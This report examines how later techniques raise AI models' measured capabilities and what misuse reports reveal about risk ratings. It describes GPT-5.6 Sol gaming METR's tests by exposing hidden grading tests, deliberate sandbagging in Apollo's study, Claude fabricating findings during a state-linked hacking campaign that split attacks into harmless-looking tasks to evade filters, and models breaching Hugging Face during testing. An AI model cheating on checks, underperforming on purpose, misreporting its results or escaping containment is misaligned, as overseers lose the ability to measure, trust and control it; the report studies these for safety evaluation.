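Researchers usually report a gain as a change in a test score, but ten extra points on one test may be much harder to get than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If a model trained with C units of computing power reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ units to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

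In one of their examples, a small language model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a verifier, a copy of the model trained to judge answers, picked the best. This combination beat a larger model from the same family that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. When there was no larger model to compare with directly, the researchers interpolated. On another maths test, using about 200 times the compute had raised scores by 20 points, so they estimated that an 8-point improvement was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the compute.

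| Technique | Gain as training compute | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9× on many tests | None | About 10× |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | More than 26× on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
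| An agent that searches through many possible solutions | More than 10× on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Training it on coding puzzles it wrote and solved itself | More than 22× on a coding test | 0.04% | Unchanged |

A single technique could therefore improve a model's score, on the test where it helped most, by more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that once obliged Anthropic to run comprehensive tests. But compute is a rough unit for measuring these gains. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers that may have used tests chosen to make their techniques look good. A huge figure can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. For one combination of techniques, the interpolation gave a 1.2-million-fold gain, and the researchers called some of these estimates implausible. The ratio is meaningless for a task such as browsing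 the web, which no amount of training would let a model do without a browser. Later experiments mostly report plain scores, which are also easier to compare with a threshold.

### Better prompts

Anyone with access to a model can change the prompt. The best-known prompting technique, asking the model to think step by step, is now much less likely to reveal unexpected capabilities because developers have built it in. OpenAI trains its current models to reason before they answer, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results against the amount of reasoning instead of giving single scores.

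People can also have the model improve its own prompts. The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model with public weights. The model attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. After each failed attempt, it read the record of what it had done and rewrote its instructions for the next one. This worked better than simply trying again and was the most effective of the five methods in the study.

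The researchers imagined an attacker with no outside help and less than $36 to spend on computing. The model started with a 58% success rate on 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students. Within the budget, the best method raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a final rate above 81%. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 58% is for a single attempt and the higher rate is for several.

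### More computing time and more attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on each task to keep costs down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised its cap to 50 million tokens per attempt in a project with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

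Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be a little over five points per doubling, and the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. An attacker with money can therefore keep raising the success rate, but each equal gain costs about twice as much as the last.

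AISI has also expressed the effect as a time horizon, a measure that METR developed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers find out how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50% or 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the 80% horizon of the best models on hacking tasks rises from about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI had used the lower cap in earlier work, knowing that it understated what models could do. Without a cap, models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

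A token cap limits models most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. One of its simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The benefit is much less regular outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five public tests. They used the same simple scaffold throughout and let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task.

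| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
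| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains behind the first two averages varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests are small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when it measures from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is very small, and every model had stopped improving within it.

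Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones. If that holds generally, cheaper computing will do more to outdate a current model's rating than that of a model from two years ago.

Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a success. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Even the 9-point gain is a generous estimate, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not anyone could have identified it. Hackers have less trouble with this because it is usually obvious when an attack has worked.

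Wei and colleagues estimated the value of extra attempts by running each challenge 12 times. If three of the 12 runs succeed, the chance that four runs drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(9, 4) / C(12, 4) = 1 − 126 / 495 ≈ 75%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Success rose with the number of attempts and with the number of steps in each, but by less and less, partly because the model tended to get stuck repeating the same command.

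METR's data show why retrying helps only up to a point. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solves about a third, never solves another third and sometimes solves the rest. Retrying could raise the share it solves from about a half to about two-thirds, but would do little for the tasks it always fails. Some targets also limit retries. An attacker can work on a copied program indefinitely, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses.

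### Further training

Davidson and colleagues found that further training typically cost less than 1% as much as a model's original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

A model can produce its own training material if something can check its work. Wei and colleagues let their model attempt 54 practice challenges, kept the 33 successful runs and trained the model on them. After five passes through this set, the model also did better on the separate test challenges, however many attempts it had. After ten passes, its single attempts at the practice challenges improved further, but its answers became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. An attacker who expects only one chance at a target might still choose ten passes, but one who can retry would not.

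Checking a model's solutions before training on them matters a good deal. In an earlier experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when they used all the solutions, and to 38.2% when they first ran the code and kept only the solutions that worked. Solutions to coding and hacking challenges can be checked automatically in this way, but someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to check it.

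Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can try to find the worst case themselves. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biological tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both areas. This result is useful evidence for a release decision, but it reflects the training methods and data of 2025, and anyone with the weights can try again with later methods.

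### Tools and agent software

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how much the choice of scaffold matters. It used five models, three scaffolds and 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model act, look at the result and act again. The second has the model write a plan before it starts. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

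Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled, and counting those as failures halves it to 14. ReAct also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tool. Finally, the gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone would put it above zero even if the scaffolds were equally good.

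METR (2026) made a similar comparison and found no clear difference between commercial coding software and its own plain scaffolds, although many people had assumed the commercial software would get far more out of a model. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

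METR attributes this to companies designing these products for a user who checks in on the work, while its tests have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though nobody was there to respond. METR had also chosen its own scaffolds with some care, so a commercial product had less room to improve on them. When a developer tests with a weak scaffold, users have more room to improve on its results. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

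A scaffold can also affect the cost of solving a task more than the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, different scaffolds changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but some used up to 40 times as many tokens as others per solved task. That difference would matter to an attacker with a fixed budget, even if a test of ability did not show it.

### Several models working together

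Most systems described as several models are copies of one model with different instructions. In METR's Triframe scaffold, for example, one copy gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. This division of labour can help because a model is often better at spotting a bad step than at not proposing one.

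A gain from teamwork in one company's model may not appear in another's. Starace found that a team of copies acting as planner, actor and rater outperformed ReAct on harder questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. The team made fewer tool calls and recovered from mistakes more often. METR's preliminary results showed the opposite pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-5 doing better in Triframe and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 doing better in plain ReAct.

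Teams of model copies can use much more computing time than a single copy, so it is hard to tell whether cooperation or the extra computing produced the gain. The search agent in Davidson's survey let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming, but it used about 80 times as much computing as a single answer. A fair comparison would give one copy the same amount of computing as the team.

These experiments also provide little evidence about teams of different models. Starace used the same model in every role to keep the comparison clean. An attacker has no reason to do so and could use one company's model for planning and another's for hacking, a combination that no developer's test of its own model would cover.

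### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three come from the same set of runs and differ only in how METR scored them, so the 24-fold range does not reflect a gain from better elicitation.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. On some tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removes all the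 data for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these runs as successes instead measures how well the model finds weaknesses in the test, though that skill is relevant to a cyber rating. METR considered none of the numbers robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

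METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. So a new scaffold might appear to raise or lower a model's time horizon just by changing how often the model cheats. Anyone comparing two measurements needs to know that the testers scored cheating the same way both times.

### When a gain bears on a rating

Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a hacking test as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model scores 40% before release, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points. A year later, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the score to 55% and cuts the margin to 5 points.

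The test also has a measurement error of 6 points either way, about what one would expect from a single attempt at each of 260 tasks. At release, the model's true score was probably between 34% and 46%, well below the 60% line. With the new scaffold, it is probably between 49% and 61%. The developer can no longer be confident that the model is below the line, so it has a reason to reopen the rating, but not yet to raise it, because the best estimate is 55%.

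A review could begin by testing the model on four times as many tasks, which would cut the error to about 3 points. A second score of 55% would then put the model between 52% and 58%. But if the second score were 59%, the developer would have to decide without a clear answer.

A model that started at 20% would still be 25 points short of 60% after the same 15-point gain, while a gain of only 4 points could matter more for a model that started at 54%.

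The developer will often know only that the scaffold added 15 points to somebody else's model. That gain is the difference between two scores, and if each score has an error of 6 points, the gain has an error of about √(6² + 6²), or 8.5. Adding the gain to the developer's own score of 40% gives an estimate of 55% with an error of about 10 points, even if the two models respond alike. The other model's gain can therefore be a reason to run a new test, but not a substitute for it.

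The gain must also be available to the people the threshold is about. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, so a method that only an expert could operate is weaker evidence that a model has reached it. Cost matters too, and Irregular suggests measuring it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $200, which would deter few criminals. The same calculation could rule out a method that needs thousands of dollars for each small result, at least until prices fall.

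### Do gains on one test carry over to another?

A developer could object that a better score on a public benchmark proves little about the ability described in the developer's threshold. The evidence partly supports this. The larger budgets added nearly 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam but almost nothing on HealthBench, and a model that learns to use a calculator improves only at tasks that involve arithmetic. Wei and colleagues trained and tested their model on challenges from the same competition, so its improvement may not extend to attacks on real companies.

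According to AISI, extra computing time seems to help most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking and mathematics, and less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. If so, cyber ratings will go out of date faster than biological ones, because running a program gives feedback within seconds, while an experiment with living cells may take weeks. This is still a hypothesis, and a model connected to an automated laboratory might get feedback sooner.

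The objection is also weaker when the gain appears on the benchmark the developer used to justify the rating, because a 15-point rise there directly weakens that justification. If the developer replies that the benchmark doesn't reflect real danger, it can no longer cite the original 40% as evidence of safety.

When the gain is on some other test, the ranking of models may be more informative than their scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking stable. If a scaffold improves several models at once, the model that was closest to the threshold is probably still the closest, so it makes sense to retest it first.

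### Gains the developer has already allowed for

A rating may already allow for later gains in a model's abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, in which a developer applies protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. An evaluator can also write its conclusion to cover later versions. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. METR could then treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, as one of those increments.

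That conclusion applied only if the model's design, its training incentives and what it was able to act on did not change in any important way. Such conditions make an allowance useful because someone can check later whether they still hold. A scaffold that gives a model new tools might break the last condition even though the model itself is unchanged.

An assumption stated as a number is even easier to check. If the developer in the example had assumed at release that users would eventually add 10 points, the new scaffold would have exceeded that allowance by half. If it had assumed 15, the gain would have been expected but would have used up the whole allowance, and the developer would then need a new estimate of further gains.

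Adding up the gains from every known technique would make that estimate too high, because the techniques overlap. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which researchers applied six improvements in turn to a programming model. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered it, and together they helped only about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. A buffer that multiplied six separate gains together would keep many harmless models under heavy restrictions. But if a developer says only that its tests "allow for future progress", without giving a figure or condition, outsiders can't tell when that progress has arrived.

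### Models that do worse in tests than in use

A model's score may also understate what it could do when it was tested, usually because of mundane faults in the testing. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The defect in Starace's experiment mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, making them look worse than they were. Safety training can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it. OpenAI therefore gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, along with the final version.

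Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to rule out. In 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research gave models arithmetic tests along with a document describing the consequences of a high score. When the document said developers would remove the skill from models that did too well, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Apollo set up this incentive on purpose, so the result shows that a model could underperform deliberately but doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

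Further training can reveal some hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring the skill back without the password. This works less well when testers can't produce good examples, which becomes more likely as models overtake the experts who test them.

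METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and disclosed internal incidents, because this suggested that worse tendencies would also have come to light. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an outside evaluator can settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

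## What can misuse reports show about a model's rating?

Once a model is on sale, criminals and spies try it on real targets with their own software, for as long as they can afford to. What they achieve can reveal abilities that pre-release tests missed, so it is evidence about the model's rating. Much of this evidence reaches the public through misuse reports, which are published or official accounts of someone using a model to cause or attempt harm.

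### Who sees misuse

| Source | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | The offender's prompts, the model's answers and which model it was | What the offender did next, and any use of other companies' models |
| Incident databases | Harms that reach the news or that someone submits | Quiet cases, prompts and model versions |
| Victims | The damage and sometimes how an intruder got in | Whether the offender used AI, and which model |
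| Security firms | Malicious software and attackers' servers, often across many victims | The offender's conversations with the model |
| Official channels | Reports that the law obliges companies to file | Events outside the legal definition, or that no company noticed |

Only the developer can see directly what its model contributed. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief, notes that private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release. But developers don't see everything either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a weapons group in Yemen that returned to Claude within hours of a rocket test to work out why the test had failed, but Anthropic saw little of the rest of the group's programme. Some customers also use services that keep no record of their conversations, and anyone can run a model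 with public weights without its developer seeing anything.

In the same report, Anthropic describes Russian-speaking spies who attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft had published its own account of the method in July 2026. That account makes it more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic described, but it isn't evidence that Claude was important to them.

### Connecting a case to a rating

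A misuse report bears on a model's capability rating only if the model did something that its rating implied it could not do. To judge this, a reviewer needs to know which version of the model the offender used, which tools the model had, and which steps it completed without human help.

The reviewer also has to ask what the offender could have done without the model. If a search engine would have worked as well, the model added little and the rating can stand. But if a weaker model would have been just as useful, both models' ratings may be too low, particularly when the threshold has a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's biology threshold does. Anthropic calls the difference a model makes "uplift" and looks at how much the model adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An offender who works ten times faster can't necessarily do anything new, so whether speed alone counts depends on the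 threshold's wording.

Finally, a safeguard may have failed while the capability rating was right. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which is not evidence about its models' abilities. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

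### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

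Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. These figures appear to leave out the work of building the software that directed the campaign. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building that software the hardest part and said people had done it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

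Outsiders doubted the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same intruders. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst quoted by Information Age, agreed that AI would let attackers operate at a larger scale but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit their own companies, were manipulating him.

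A model can be dangerous through what it does with ordinary tools, so the complaint about off-the-shelf techniques matters less for a rating than it may seem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group used 30 attack techniques, no more than some low-risk offenders did. The group stood out for its scaffolding, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. If Anthropic's testers used weaker scaffolding, the campaign may have revealed an ability that their tests missed.

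Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. That is a large saving in labour, but a state can probably assemble a team of that size.

Anthropic responded to the failed safeguards by banning the accounts and improving its filters for cyber misuse. It didn't mention a rating in its report or identify the version of Claude involved. Its policy at the time listed cyber operations only as an area for further investigation, and had no capability threshold for hacking that the campaign could have shown Claude had crossed. OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so the same evidence would have been a good reason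 to reopen a lower rating under that framework. A reviewer would then have needed to know how well the victims had defended themselves and how often the operators had to correct Claude.

### Cases from 2026

Another hacking case gives stronger evidence of ability. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products even while its members were away. The group found several flaws in one major product and confirmed them in its own lab. It also found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. Finding unknown flaws is much closer than running familiar tools to what cyber thresholds describe. But Anthropic doesn't name the product or say which Claude model the group used, so outsiders can't check the flaws or tell which model's rating they bear on.

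Anthropic names the models in two of the report's five biology cases. In the first, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. If so, the models did nothing beyond their ratings, and the safeguards on the stronger models worked. But the reasoning is partly circular, because Anthropic supported its judgement by saying it matched what it already believed about the two models. An independent biologist would have to read the messages to test that belief.

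In the second case, a reseller's customer had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. Anthropic's filters let it through because the research focused on weakening the virus. This case is more directly relevant to a rating because it concerns how much a recent model can help an expert. But Anthropic doesn't report how good the application was or how long the scientists would have needed to write it themselves.

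Anthropic judged its models' biological ability from tests. Those tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it released recent ones, most notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards. It concluded from the misuse cases that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

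In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to tell from the cases whether the research was connected in any way to a weapons programme. The viruses already cause disease in parts of the world, and scientists have peaceful reasons to study them. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm. These points are a serious objection to counting the cases as misuse, but they matter less for a capability rating, because a model that can do expert work for a well-meaning virologist could do it for anyone else who gets past its safeguards.

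### Why counting reports misleads

Suppose people have reported 40 cases of misuse for one model and 10 for another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 5 million, the second has five times as many reported cases per user. Developers don't usually publish the number of users for each model, let alone how many of them ask about hacking or biology.

Offenders also make themselves hard to count. Some use stolen access keys, so their activity appears under the key owner's name. The grant application came from an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen customers. A Russian drone project involved nine accounts, but its members used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning an account may also just shift the misuse elsewhere. One platform for life scientists got back onto Claude within days of a ban, and it sent another company's model the questions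 that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model it was or whether it answered them.

A misuse report can name the wrong model. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. It also found a reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model. A victim, or even the offender, could therefore report the wrong model in good faith.

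Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues used a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify the offenders' techniques. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also adds up the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so it can rise even if the model contributes no more than before.

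Publicity can produce more reports of AI misuse, as it does with drugs, and can also distort individual cases. CyberScoop wrote that the espionage group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of breaches among about 30 targets. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the researchers in the 2026 biology cases as using the models to develop such weapons, well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Anyone who builds a database from news stories will copy these errors.

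### Could regulators compare models as they compare drugs?

Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to partly compensate for the lack of usage figures. In principle, AI regulators could use the same method to check whether hacking makes up an unusually large share of one model's misuse reports.

With present data, the result could reflect how each developer looks for misuse. Suppose offenders make 100 hacking attempts and 400 fraud attempts on each of two models. The first developer has a strong cyber team and catches 60% of the hacking but 10% of the fraud, so it reports 60 hacking cases and 40 frauds. The second catches 10% of both, so it reports 10 hacking cases and 40 frauds. Hacking makes up 60% of the first model's reports and 20% of the second's, a ratio of 3, even though offenders misused both models in the same way.

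A fair comparison would need one database covering many developers, with common categories of harm, reliable records of model versions and a way to remove duplicates. It would also need many reports from people who see misuse of every company's models, such as victims and security firms, because developers mostly report on their own models. Comparing two models from the same developer would avoid some of these problems, but not if one model has stricter filters or costs more. Even a real difference might mean only that offenders find one model's safeguards easier to get around.

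### A reporting system for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public system for reporting harm from AI, modelled on those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. It draws on 21 studies of US reporting systems and compares the design of 11 existing ones. One of the 11, the AI Incident Database, already covers AI. It is run outside government, relies on voluntary reports and offers reporters no formal legal protection.

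Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and other companies could report less severe harms voluntarily. The list would start narrow, because broad criteria can overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and officials would revise it regularly. A developer that reported promptly and openly would have some protection from punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent. Reports would go to a central point and then to the agency with expertise in the field, such as the FDA for medical devices. Researchers would have access to anonymised data.

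Gailmard and colleagues give evidence from other sectors that reporting systems can find hazards. Pilots can report near misses to a NASA-run system without risking their licences, and the paper credits this kind of confidentiality with a much better safety culture in aviation. The US road safety regulator requires developers of automated driving systems to send it accident data within a day, which helps it spot software faults in time for a recall. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, identified some harmful drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

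These successes may not carry over fully to AI misuse. A pilot who admits a mistake usually wants safer flights, but someone who has used a model to rob a company will not report it, so the system would depend on developers and victims noticing. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reporting works only if people can recognise a reportable event, and that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on usage. Their short list could also leave out the cases most useful for a rating. Neither the bird flu researcher nor whoever wrote the grant application is known to have harmed anyone, so a developer might not have to report either case, even if the model had shown an unexpected ability.

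### One good case and a quiet year

A single case can show that a rating is too low, even if there are few other reports. This happens when a developer has rated a model as unable to do something dangerous, but the logs show the model doing it for someone who couldn't have managed otherwise. The developer can check the case by giving the same model the same tools and task and seeing whether it succeeds again.

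A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a rating is right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is really above a threshold its developer placed it below. If it is, there is a 30% chance that a well-documented misuse report will show this within a year. If the rating is right, there is still a 1% chance of a similar report that turns out to be mistaken. After a year without one, the chance that the rating is too low has fallen only from 20% to about 15%:

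(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

If a report does appear, the chance rises to about 88%:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 88%

A vague report is weaker evidence than a detailed one. If similar vague reports appear for 10% of correctly rated models, the chance that the rating is too low rises only to 43%.

A year without reported misuse is even weaker evidence about a model's risk if few people can use the model or its developer is unlikely to notice misuse. Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models up to August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. But it had not opened Mythos to the general public, and it had given Fable 5 stronger safeguards, so offenders had less opportunity to misuse either model. The 11 months without biology filters pose a similar problem, because Anthropic discovered the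 platform for life scientists when a filter blocked one of its requests, and it couldn't get such leads while the filters were off.

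## Has a released model's rating been reopened so far?

As of early December 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have publicly raised or lowered an AI model's risk rating after its release. A company could have changed a rating without announcing it, and would have little to announce if a review left the rating unchanged. Developers also replace their models every few months and rate each new version separately, so a developer worried about an old model could retire it instead of changing its rating.

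The closest cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some are disputes over released models, and in others the developer acted on its doubts before release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing autonomy test

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model acting deceptively or against its developer's wishes. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that they apply only if the model can also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

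The dispute was over OpenAI's second judgement, about autonomy, which decided what the High rating required in practice. Nobody was asking OpenAI to change the rating itself. OpenAI based the autonomy judgement on indirect tests and its experts' opinion, and it has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Later evidence could easily overturn such a finding, and five months later OpenAI's models worked on their own for days.

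### GPT-5.6 Sol before and after the July incident

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and rated the model High for cybersecurity. It tested whether the model was Critical by giving Sol a large computing budget to look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol worked on this for days and gained partial control of some programs, but it never completed a working attack of critical severity. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work.

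The results of outside tests in the same system card were broadly consistent with this. Irregular found that Sol could solve 19 of 197 challenges involving unknown flaws in real products but still struggled against hardened targets. In AISI's test, Sol successfully attacked a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if it already had access to them.

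On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable internal model had broken into Hugging Face's systems while the company was internally testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The company treated this as both a containment failure and evidence of what its models could do. AISI's simulations had suggested that models like Sol could sustain long, complicated attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the incident implied they could do so in the real world.

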